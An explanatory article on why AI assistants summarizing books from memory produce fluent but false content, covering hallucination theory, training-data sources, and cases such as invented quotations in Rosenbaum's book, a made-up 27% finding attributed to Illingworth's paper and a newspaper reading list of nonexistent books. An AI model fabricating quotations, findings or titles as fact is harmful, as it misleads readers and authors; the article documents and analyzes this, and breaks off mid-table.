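# How AI assistants should summarize books they may not reliably remember

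## What a language model can know about a book

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them what a novel is about, what a study argues or where a quotation comes from. Often the user gives only a title. The assistant can write a summary from memory, using what the model learned about the book in training, or from the text, if the user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it, and the two kinds of summary can look alike.

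A user might ask an assistant to "Summarize chapter 7 of this book" for three different books. The first is Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. The second is Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, a nonfiction book with far fewer readers, subtitled *The Fight to Save the Iraqis America Left Behind*. The third is an imaginary novel published in November 2026, after the model's training ended. The right answer for Austen is well known. Jane Bennet rides to Netherfield, gets soaked and falls ill, and her sister Elizabeth walks three miles through the mud to nurse her. A model can write an equally confident paragraph about the other two books.

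### Why the answer is fluent either way

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the result of this training by comparing spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows patterns, so a model stops making spelling mistakes once it has seen enough examples. But a model that hasn't learned a pet's birthday can't work it out, because the date doesn't follow a pattern.

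A chapter summary has a regular form but mostly irregular contents. A model with thousands of plot summaries in its training data will begin "In chapter 7" and continue in the present tense with a character and a setback, whatever the book. If the model has learned the contents, nearly all the probability for the next name falls on the correct one, such as "Jane". If it has not, the probability spreads over many names that would suit that kind of book, and the program picks one. A wrong name then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how one early mistake can lead to others in a "snowball effect".

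Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test this rule on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. Write err_iiv for the share of the mixture that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), and err for the share of errors in what the model itself generates. Then

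err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. |V|/|E| is also small if a question has one right answer and hundreds of plausible wrong ones. A model that cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones will then generate wrong ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

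Language models can get titles wrong in much the same way they get birthdays wrong. When Kalai and his colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer science dissertation but wrong.

The proof describes models fresh from pretraining, but later training can teach a model to write "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues do not count as an error. Models also have internal signals that partly predict whether their answers are true. Plots are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone who has never read a particular vampire story can still guess that the vampire is killed with a stake at the end. Some guesses about an unread chapter will therefore be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot.

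### How a book gets into a model

A language model can learn a book most fully from the book's own text. Companies seldom describe how they use such text, but a copyright suit against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, revealed a good deal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and trained on selections from this library. The training data for two of its models included only a fraction of the scanned books, so the company can have a copy of a book that a given model never learned from. The pirated files included five copies of one plaintiff's *The Good Nurse* and one copy of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*. The court complained that Anthropic had resisted putting on record which copies it used for training.

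Before training, engineers also removed repeated text such as headers, footers and page numbers from the files. A model can learn from such a file what happens in chapter 7, and perhaps some of the wording, but not which page anything is on.

Excerpts from a book can appear online without the full text. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took ten random passages from each of 571 works of fiction and searched the web for a ten-word string from each passage. For books in copyright, the sites with the most hits included the homework sites Course Hero and Quizlet, the study-guide site LitCharts, and Goodreads, where readers post reviews and favorite quotations. Because the passages were not chosen for being famous, a good part of many copyrighted books must be online in fragments.

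A language model may learn something about a book from scattered quotations alone. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) tested fourteen saved stages of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, by asking it to fill in missing names in passages from four novels. On *Pride and Prejudice* and another out-of-copyright novel, the scores rose sharply late in training, probably when the model reached the full texts. On J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, the model gave a correct answer early and its scores then stayed fairly level, as one would expect if quotations were scattered through the data. This is weak evidence, because OLMo's scores were very low throughout and the researchers could not match the stages to particular parts of the data.

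A model can also learn about a book from what others write about it, and how much it learns depends on the genre of that writing. A review usually gives the premise and a verdict but leaves out the ending. An encyclopedia article summarizes the plot briefly. In *New Alignment Methods for Discriminative Book Summarization* (2013), the Wikipedia plot summaries of 439 books averaged 369 words, not counting common words such as "the". Study guide summaries in an earlier collection of 31 books averaged 6,800. Guides such as SparkNotes and CliffsNotes also summarize books chapter by chapter, regularly enough that the training examples in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) pair single chapters with summaries from such guides. A model trained on study guides could answer the request about Austen's chapter 7 even if none of the novel was in its training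 data. Johnson's book is much less likely to have such a guide, because guides cover the books on school and university reading lists.

A language model can learn a book's plot and characters from film and television adaptations, along with things the author never wrote. In the BBC's 1995 serial of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, Mr. Darcy swims in a lake, which he never does in Austen's novel. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in its prompt, which tells the model to summarize the book itself, "NOT any adaptation like a film or TV show".

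The least informative sources are mentions, such as a line in a bibliography, an entry in a publisher's list, or a "see also". They show that the book exists, and sometimes more. The subtitle of Johnson's book reveals its premise, so a model that has seen only the full title in training can still write two sensible sentences about the book.

A model cannot have learned about the novel of November 2026 by any of these routes, except perhaps through advance publicity. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for software developers, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1 and February 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Training data can extend past this date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*,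 Haiku 4.5's data run to July 2025, so a book from that spring may have left a few early reviews in the data and little else. *Memorization* (2025) tested how much of 32 books a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce. The model generally reproduced more of the books that had more reader ratings, but popularity made no difference among books published after the cutoff.

### Levels of detail

Claims about a book run from the general to the minute, and each step down the scale needs a richer source.

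| Level of detail | Example: *Pride and Prejudice* | Routes that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Jane Austen published it in 1813 | Any mention |
| Premise | A rich bachelor moves in near a family with five unmarried daughters | Reviews, publishers' descriptions, some subtitles |
| Plot or main argument | Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first proposal and accepts a later one | Encyclopedia articles, study guides, films (with changes), full text |
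| Chapter contents | In chapter 7 Jane falls ill at Netherfield | Study guides, full text |
| Exact wording | The novel opens "It is a truth universally acknowledged" | Full text, quotations |
| Page number | The page of a given edition on which a sentence stands | Citations that name the edition, scans that keep their page numbers |

A model can know a book at one level of this scale without knowing it at all the levels below. Many people can recite Austen's opening words but could not say what happens in chapter 7, and a model that learned a book from quotation pages is in much the same position. A model's source knowledge of a text is what it knows about that text and at which of these levels. Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a passage word for word, or nearly so. A model may have none of it for a book whose plot it can recount correctly.

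How well a model knows a book depends on the model as well as the book. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels, sometimes from the title and author alone and sometimes with the full text in the prompt. Given only the title and author of *Carmilla*, Sheridan Le Fanu's 1872 vampire story, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the plot largely right, including the minor characters and the anagrams in the vampire's names. The much smaller GLM 4 got the premise right, a young woman drawn to a female vampire, but almost nothing else. It named the heroine Mary Russell and had her living with an aunt, Mrs. Grose.

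### Names for the errors and for the doubt

Mistakes like GLM 4's come in two kinds. Confabulation, which much of the literature calls hallucination, is plausible, specific content that a model produces without a reliable basis. For example, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 added a diary in an attic, written by a "Miss Millicent", to *Carmilla*. Le Fanu's story has no such diary. Misattribution gives real words or ideas to the wrong person, book or place in a book. Mrs. Grose, for example, is a real character, but she is the housekeeper in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*.

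A model is prone to this kind of error when it only partly knows a book. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when ChatGPT filled in missing names in passages from *The Silmarillion*, it wrongly answered Aragorn, a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, four times. It never answered Melkor, although that was the correct name in eight cases. The model had apparently recognized Tolkien as the author and guessed a famous name from his work.

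When Hicke and colleagues gave models only a novel's title and author, 23% of the summary sentences matched no chapter of the book, compared with 5% when they gave the text. These figures cover all the novels and models. The summaries left out 42% of chapters when the models had only the title and author, and 27% when they had the text. An unmatched sentence need not be false. In Wikipedia's summaries, 9% of sentences matched no chapter, often because they gave background, and the language model that did the matching made some mistakes. Still, the gap between 23% and 5% is too wide for background remarks to explain.

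Having the text does not always lead to a better summary. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics both from the text and from memory. The summary from the text was usually judged more complete, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the summary from memory won many of the comparisons. The same two models judged the summaries. They saw only the two summaries and looked for missing events, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favor.

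Three more terms describe how an assistant handles uncertainty. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an assistant makes a hundred claims about what chapters contain, each with 80% confidence, about eighty should be true. Abstention is declining to make a claim, as in "I don't know what happens in chapter 7." OpenAI classes abstentions separately from accurate answers and errors. Hedging is making a claim but marking it as uncertain, as in "I think Jane falls ill in chapter 7."

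### What the assistant could say

Of the three requests, the one about Johnson's book is the hardest to handle. Suppose the assistant knows the premise, a campaign to bring to safety Iraqis who had worked for the United States, and does not know what is in chapter 7. It could do any of the following:

- Refuse. The assistant says that it cannot summarize the chapter, and leaves it there.
- Answer in full with a general warning. It writes a complete summary of chapter 7 and adds a line saying that AI can make mistakes.
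- Say only what it knows. It describes the campaign, says that it does not know how the chapters divide the story, and stops.
- Mark the certainty of each claim. It states the premise flatly, and attaches "probably", "I am guessing" or a percentage to anything it offers about the chapter.
- Get the text. It asks the user to paste the chapter, or looks for it with a search tool. Length is rarely an obstacle now: by Anthropic's figures Claude Fable 5.1 can take in roughly 555,000 words at once, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* has a little under half a million. But the user may have no digital copy, and a search may turn up only reviews.

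## Three real cases of invented quotations, contents and titles

In May 2026 an imprint of BenBella Books published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum, who disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude. Within a week the New York Times had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. Its report, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* (2026), reprinted in the Miami Herald, includes replies from four of the people quoted, whose quotations were each wrong in a different way.

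### Four kinds of false quotation

In a chapter about AI lies, Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that "the most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror", followed by a remark about Asimov's laws and training data. Swisher told the Times that she never said it. Invented quotations are hard to check because there may be no source to open. Swisher has published columns, books and many hours of podcasts, so a search might find nothing only because nobody transcribed the right episode. The checker has to ask the author where the words came from and, if the author can't answer, ask the speaker. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), an essay for Fortune, Rosenbaum writes that he has now quoted Swisher correctly in the revised edition and confirmed the quotation with her by text.

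Two quotations in another chapter were attributed to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. One begins "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth" and continues "they're how we construct truth". Barrett replied that neither quotation is in the book and that both are wrong. This kind of error is the easiest to catch, because anyone with an electronic copy can search it for a few consecutive words from the quotation. If they are not there, the quotation is false. But a checker who only asked whether the sentence sounded like Barrett might well have passed it, since Barrett is known for the idea that the brain constructs emotions. Barrett actually holds that emotions are not reactions at all, and tends to avoid the concept of truth. A model that had learned the book's premise but not its sentences could easily produce a quotation like this.

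The remark from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine. Rosenbaum cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence* for it, but she had said it in 2023 on the radio show *Marketplace Tech*. A checker who searches the book won't find the words, and may delete something Broussard really said. Asking Broussard whether she said it may get a yes, which would leave the wrong source in place. Even her comment to the Times left open whether the quotation was invented or misattributed. So the checker needs to search for the words everywhere, and then check the cited source separately.

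The mix-up is understandable. *Marketplace Tech* ran a two-part interview with Broussard in April 2023, probably the one in question. The second part, Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023), is about her later book, *More Than a Glitch*. But it opens with "technochauvinism", her word for the belief that technological solutions are superior to others, and she had already used that word in *Artificial Unintelligence*. A person or a model that linked the word with the earlier book could have attributed the remark to that book. The published transcript is edited, so anyone who wants Broussard's exact words has to listen to the recording.

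The fourth quotation was part real and part invented. Rosenbaum quoted Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, on "a form of ideological supremacy" that uses falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". The first phrase is accurate. McIntyre told the Times that he had not said the second verbatim, and that "societal value" in particular looked wrong to him. A checker who searched for the opening words would have found a real source and might have stopped there. Catching this error requires comparing the whole quotation with the source. Asking McIntyre whether he agreed with the sentence would not have caught it, because he found the ideas consistent with his work and thought one might say the same thing about it without the quotation marks.

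Quotations from interviews are even harder to check, because the only source may be a recording that the author keeps. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whom Rosenbaum names as an interviewee, describes such a case in *Grifters Gonna Grift* (2026). He calls the author "Dave" but quotes the Times headline about the book. Some months before publication, he received the final galley and found himself quoted as insisting on the importance of "ground truth", a term he says he has never used. He asked for the recordings, transcribed them with software and searched the text for his quotations, but found nothing close to them.

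Rushkoff says Rosenbaum then suggested that the words might be a paraphrase or come from another of Rushkoff's works, and that changing the quotation would be easier than hunting for it. Rushkoff says he then wrote new quotations to suit the chapter's argument. This is only his side of the story. He concluded that AI had written the book, which Rosenbaum denies. If his account is right, asking the speaker also has limits, because Rushkoff could now honestly approve a quotation that is nowhere on the recording.

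### How the quotations survived editing

Rosenbaum later said that 26 quotations were faulty, in a book with more than 400 citations. In *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, Harbinger (2026) reports about 20 fabricated quotations, which some 30 people who worked on the book missed. The two figures may count different things, since Broussard's remark had the wrong source but was not fabricated.

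The manuscript had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum writes that AI's early mistakes were sloppy and easy to spot and fix, such as dead links, false DOI numbers (the codes that identify academic papers) and quotations with no source. Some of the errors that read cleanly stayed in. Landymore, in *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit*, quotes a similar explanation from Rosenbaum's interview with the technology site Ars Technica: "We look at it, it looks right." According to AI Directory's short summary of that interview, Rosenbaum had even marked the notes that came from AI before they went to a fact-checker and copy editors. If that is correct, the checkers knew which passages to suspect.

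An editor can tell from close reading that a sentence is clumsy or contradicts the page before, but not that Barrett never wrote it. The 4,000 changes are therefore poor evidence of how many sources anyone opened. Rosenbaum writes that his editors and proofreaders did challenge citations, but evidently not for every quotation. Ben Mullin, the Times reporter, began by asking whether Rosenbaum had a citation for one quotation, attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Rosenbaum recalls that by the end of that afternoon, Mullin was convinced he had a story.

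Rosenbaum writes that AI also introduced errors during editing, when it "fixed" some quotations. The assistant had the real words in front of it and changed them, perhaps as it would change any other sentence in a passage it had been told to polish. This differs from confabulating a quotation from memory, and even a model that remembered every book perfectly could do it. Such an edit might have produced the McIntyre quotation, with its accurate opening and smoother second half, but that is a guess.

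Rosenbaum told the Times that he used ChatGPT and Claude during research, writing and editing, but the Times did not match the errors to either tool. Swisher and Rushkoff both blame ChatGPT, but neither gives evidence that Claude was not responsible. Knowing what Rosenbaum asked for would help at least as much as knowing which tool made each error. Asking an assistant without a search tool to find something Swisher has said about AI and morality requires exact wording from memory, while asking it to tighten a page does not. An assistant might also have summarized an interview in the speaker's voice, and someone might then have put the summary in quotation marks. Landymore reports that both the Times and Ars Technica have published quotations that turned out to be AI summaries or fabrications. Without the chat logs, an outsider cannot tell how many of the 26 came from a model's poor knowledge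 of a source and how many from its poor handling of a text it had been given.

Rosenbaum also asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and his essay prints the answer as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The words are presumably exact and the speaker is correctly named, but the answer is only text that a model generated on request, so it does not establish OpenAI's position.

### A memory effect in a study of poems

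An assistant can also invent a work's findings. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but Illingworth knew that it proved nothing of the kind.

The paper, whose title begins "Rhyme and reason: using poetry", appeared in *Climate Risk Management* in 2018, though Claude dated it to 2019. Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and one in Bristol that works with refugees and people seeking asylum. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, which the researchers analyzed to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. Illingworth and Jack did not study memory, and the number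 27% does not appear in the paper.

The summary got both the kind of study and its result wrong. To find that poetry improves memory by 27%, researchers would need a memory test and something to compare the scores with. A reader who trusted the summary would believe that an experiment took place when none did.

Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper, a link to it or only its title, so it is unclear whether Claude was summarizing from memory. The errors suggest that it was, because a model with the paper in its prompt would have had the correct year and a description of the workshops. With little more than the title, it would know that the paper was about poetry and have to guess the rest, and the effect of rhyme on memory is a natural guess. Other explanations are possible, such as a link that failed to open or a fetched page that lacked the full text. Illingworth also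 describes the summary without reproducing it, and identifies the model only as the top one at the time. The case is good evidence that such an error can happen, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

Illingworth observes that a precise figure such as 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". Trusting such a figure is sensible when a person wrote it, because people normally have to measure or look up a figure before writing it down. But a language model can produce "27%" as easily as "considerably", because summaries of experiments usually contain a percentage. The figure still makes the claim more convincing.

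In Illingworth's experience, assistants have improved a lot since April. He now rarely sees invented references, and the problem he meets instead is overclaiming, where the source is real but the summary goes beyond it. For example, a correlation becomes a cause, or a limitation the researchers admitted becomes a key finding. He asks the assistant to give the original source for every factual statement and the exact sentence that supports it. He warns that it can invent that sentence too, especially if it cannot search the web, so the request is useful only because it gives the user something to check, which takes about two minutes. Harbinger reports the same advice from Rosenbaum, who now recommends clicking every link and confirming that the exact words are on the page.

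### Ten books that do not exist

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a special section called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". Only five of the 15 books it recommended were real, according to an NPR report on Connecticut Public, *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The real ones included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, Jess Walter's *Beautiful Ruins* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*. The list attributed most of the other titles to well-known living novelists and described plots that suited those authors.

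The descriptions of four invented books appear in the NPR report, in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, which broke the story, and in Bauder's (2025) Associated Press report, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Each description is close to something the novelist really wrote.

| Invented book | Plot in the list | A real book by the same author |
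|---|---|---|
| *Tidewater Dreams*, Isabel Allende | A family in a coastal town faces rising seas and uncovers old secrets, with touches of magical realism | *The House of the Spirits*, a magical realist saga about several generations of a family |
| *The Last Algorithm*, Andy Weir | A programmer discovers that a conscious AI has been secretly influencing world events | *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by applying science |
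| *The Rainmakers*, Percival Everett | In a near-future American West, artificial rain has become a luxury | *Watershed*, about a hydrologist drawn into a conflict over water in the West |
| *Nightshade Market*, Min Jin Lee | Life in the underground economy of Seoul | *Pachinko*, about a Korean family in Japan, some of whom run gambling parlors |

The descriptions even placed the books in their authors' careers, calling *Tidewater Dreams* Allende's "first climate fiction novel" and *The Last Algorithm* "another science-driven thriller" from Weir. A model that has learned what an author tends to write about can make up a likely next book, but whether the author wrote it is another arbitrary fact, like the pet's birthday.

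So knowing the authors well was not much protection. An admirer of Allende who read the description would have found nothing out of character in it. Lee knew at once that *Nightshade Market* was not hers, and posted that she had not written it and would not be writing it, but anyone else would have had to look it up. Whether a book exists is easy to check. A new novel by a famous writer will be in library catalogs, in bookshops and on the publisher's website, so a search that finds nothing is nearly conclusive. Failing to find a remark that Swisher might have made on a podcast is weaker evidence. The checker has to search for the title and the author together, because 404 Media reported that the list also credited some books to people who had not written them, and a search for the title alone could turn up a real book by someone else.

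Nobody seems to have made that search. The writer, a freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI in his research and not double-checking the results. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he told 404 Media. King Features, the Hearst company that supplied the section to both newspapers, said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, which its policy forbade, and fired him. Bauder could not find out who at King Features was responsible for editing the list, and both newspapers said their newsrooms had no part in producing it. Neither Bauder nor NPR names the AI tool or gives Buscaglia's prompt, so we can't tell how he worded the request or whether the tool had access to a search engine.

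Rosenbaum's book is therefore better evidence than the list that such errors are hard to find. Its false quotations remained after five rounds of editing. The list apparently went to print without anyone checking its titles, most of which could have been exposed as false in a few minutes with a library catalog.

### Errors that pass because they read well

Still, somebody had to lay out and print the reading list, and editors had to work through Rosenbaum's chapters. The errors in both read smoothly enough that a casual reader had no reason to stop. If people check an assistant's work mainly by reading it, they will remove the errors that look wrong and leave the others. Published cases like these are the errors left after that filtering, so they cannot show how often assistants make mistakes. They do suggest that reading will catch fewer errors as assistants improve, because once a model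 stops producing dead links and impossible references, readers have fewer warnings that nearby sentences may also be invented.

The errors were discovered because Mullin asked for a source, Swisher knew what she had said, and Illingworth knew what he had measured. Illingworth writes that if the paper had been somebody else's, he could not have told from the summary alone that anything was wrong. Most people who ask an assistant to summarize a book are in that position, because they have not read it.

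## Fifty famous books summarized from memory

A reader who does not know a book can still check an assistant's summary against a good human-written one. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) makes this comparison for fifty well-known works of fiction, from the *Iliad* to *A Game of Thrones*, using SparkNotes summaries as the standard. Six models each summarized every book five times, for 1,500 summaries in total, with only the title and author and no internet access. Their instructions were to write "a very detailed summary of the plot", including every key development and the conclusion, and to exclude film and television adaptations.

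Two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, were commercial products of undisclosed size. The other four were small enough to run locally: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Mistral with 7 billion, and Microsoft's Phi4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion each.

The same six models also graded the summaries. Each graded summaries by all six, including its own, without being told which model had written them. The grading prompt contained the new summary, the one from SparkNotes, and instructions to ignore outside knowledge. Scores ranged from 1, for a summary with no meaningful relationship to the original, to 10, for a perfect match. A 5 meant that the summary covered about half of the core elements, and a 7 meant that it covered all the major events and characters but simplified the subplots.

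### Scores by model and by book

Gemini 2.0 wrote the best summaries, with an average score of 7.9, followed by GPT-4o-mini with 7.5. Llama and Mistral tied for last with 5.9. On the scoring scale, this means the best model covered all the major events of a typical book, while the weakest two covered most of them but missed key details.

These averages depend heavily on the judges, though. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini were also the strictest judges, giving an average of 5.4, while Mistral gave the same summaries an average of 8.8. That is a gap of 3.4 points, compared with only 2.0 between the best and worst writers. Coronado-Blázquez saw no problem in Mistral's written justifications, but Mistral took off few points for faults that other judges treated as serious. If the strict judges are right, a typical summary covered little more than half of what mattered.

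The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. The average scores given by Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini differed by at most 0.2 points for each of the other four models, but by 0.4 and 0.9 points for the summaries these two had written. Gemini 2.0 scored its own summaries 0.8 points above the next best, the only sign in the study that a judge favored its own work. It also had the highest average overall, so its summaries may have deserved some of that lead.

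Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.46. Coronado-Blázquez uses three others to show how much the spread of scores could vary from book to book.

| Book | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| *The Bell Jar* | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| *The Man in the High Castle* | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Scores for *The Man in the High Castle* range from close to the minimum to nearly perfect, with few near the average. The quality of the summary a user gets for this book therefore depends heavily on which model they ask.

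Older books scored no better than newer ones, long books scored no better than short ones, and genre made no clear difference. But all fifty books are famous enough to have a study guide, so the test cannot show how far scores would fall for a book with few readers, such as Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*.

### A time machine and a new ending

Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* takes place in an America that Germany and Japan have divided between them after winning the Second World War. Llama gave the DeepSeek model's summary of it 1 out of 10. Coronado-Blázquez prints Llama's report but not the summary. According to the report, the summary included an amateur scientist, "Franklod Farnsworth", who invents a time machine, and a character named Joe Levenstein. Neither the characters nor the time machine are in Dick's novel. The report also says that the summary ended with changeable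 history and multiple realities, and that it kept the name of Mr. Tagomi, a Japanese official, but changed his character.

Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the model used Amazon's television series instead of the novel, despite the prompt. The multiple realities in the summary do resemble the series, in which some characters cross into parallel worlds. But Farnsworth is not in the series either, so the adaptation can explain only part of the summary.

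Llama's report contains errors of its own. It lists the omission of the film *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy* as a fault in the summary, but this is a novel in Dick's book and a film only in the television version. The report also refers to "Frank Childan", which combines the names of Robert Childan, an antiques dealer, and Frank Frink, a craftsman. The judge seems to have used its own faulty memory of the story, which should have played no part in the comparison. The low score is probably still right, but the reasons given for it are unreliable.

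In other cases, Llama's stated reason for a very low score was that the summary copied Wikipedia word for word. Models do memorize some text verbatim, but Coronado-Blázquez checked and found no shared passages or even a similar structure. Hicke and colleagues also found little copying when they compared model summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's. On a scale from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences, summaries generated from the title and author alone scored about 3.6, compared with 1.2 for pairs of Wikipedia summaries of different novels.

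Llama's own summary of *Brave New World* erred differently, with most of the right characters but the wrong events. In Aldous Huxley's novel, Bernard Marx brings John and his mother, Linda, from a reservation in New Mexico to London. John cannot bear the life there, withdraws to a lighthouse, whips himself in penance and kills himself. According to Gemini 2.0's report, in Llama's version John studies at a "World State University" and leads the tribe, Linda travels to London to give birth to Bernard, and Lenina, the woman John loves, is married to another man. The report calls the ending "completely fabricated".

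Gemini 2.0 gave Llama's summary of *Brave New World* 5 out of 10. The scale's wording helps to explain why, since the descriptions of 3 and 4 mention errors but those of 5 to 8 mention only what a summary covers, simplifies or leaves out. A judge can therefore give a 5 to a summary that contains about half of the story, whatever else it adds. Gemini gave GPT-4o-mini's summary of *Catch-22* a 7 and listed mostly omissions, the worst of which was Snowden, the airman whose death changes how the hero sees the war. That summary would give readers an incomplete idea of the book, but it scored only two points higher than Llama's, which would give them a false idea of *Brave New World*.

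The judge also marked a true statement as wrong. Llama wrote that Bernard is an Alpha-Plus, a member of the highest caste, which he is in Huxley's novel. The report counts this as an inaccuracy because the SparkNotes summary implied only that he was an Alpha. Such errors must be common with long books. The reference summaries of *Atlas Shrugged* and *Don Quixote* contain at most about one word per page of the original. A "very detailed" summary will include events that such a short one omits, and a judge without the book can't reliably tell which are true and which are invented.

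### Why word matching missed the errors

Coronado-Blázquez also scored every summary with two older automatic measures, ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE counts words and phrases that the summary shares with the reference. In its basic form,

ROUGE-n = (sequences of n words in the reference that also occur in the summary) / (all sequences of n words in the reference)

If the reference summary contains "John retreats to a lighthouse and kills himself", the false sentence "John retreats to a lighthouse and marries Lenina" shares six of its eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75. The true sentence "The Savage hides in an old tower, where he commits suicide" shares none and scores 0. In the study, ROUGE-1 scores were around 0.5 for every model and sometimes varied by half between runs of the same model on the same book. Much of that variation could come from word choice.

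BERTScore is more forgiving of paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. If the reference has the vectors x₁ to xₖ and the summary y₁ to yₘ, all scaled to length 1, then

recall = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Recall matches each token of the reference to the closest token anywhere in the summary and averages the closeness of these matches. Precision does the same in the other direction, and the final score, F1, is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). "Suicide" can now match "kills". But "marries" can also match "kills" fairly well, since both are verbs for something that John does at the end of the story. A wrong character's name can match the right one because both are names. And if an invented ending takes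 up fifty words of a 600-word summary, the other 550 still match as before.

BERTScores computed with one commonly used language model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95 whatever the quality of the text, according to the software's documentation, *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*. Coronado-Blázquez therefore read too much into the study's scores, which were all between about 0.85 and 0.9, by taking them as a sign that the models understood the task and knew the books. The developers offer a conversion that spreads the scores out. In an example in the software guide, *BERTScore*, it turns 0.959 into 0.759. The same conversion turns 0.9 into about 0.41 and 0.85 into about 0.11.

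The guide also warns that with many language models, the software cuts off texts after 510 tokens. A detailed plot summary can easily be longer, in which case the software doesn't score its ending. This may have happened with *Brave New World*, but Coronado-Blázquez does not give his settings.

Neither measure correlated significantly with the judges' scores. Coronado-Blázquez takes this as evidence that the judges caught errors that the measures missed. The printed reports support that, but inconsistent judges would also have weakened the correlation.

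### Remembering compared with reading

Fu and colleagues, a team that includes Coronado-Blázquez, compared summaries written from memory with summaries written from the text, a comparison missing from the scores above. For each of 25 classics, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries from memory and five with the text. A judge then compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text, which makes 25 pairs per book for each model. A pair scored 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the text was, and 0 for a tie. A book's total can therefore range from −25, if the summary from the text was more complete in every pair, to 25, if the summary from memory was.

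Averaged over all the books, summaries written from the text beat those written from memory for both writers and both judges. Many books had totals below −20, meaning the summary from the text won more than twenty of the 25 comparisons. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.4 to 0.9 made little difference. The totals count wins but don't measure their size, so a book can get −25 whether its summaries from memory were very bad or each left out just one more minor character than the summary from the text.

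Four books stood out from the rest.

| Book | Result | Explanation that Fu and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | Memory won in most cases, with large changes at the higher temperature | The story is experimental and does not run in a straight line |
| *The Divine Comedy* | 19 to 25 with Gemini as the writer, far lower with GPT-4.1 | Some of Gemini's summaries from the text were incomplete |
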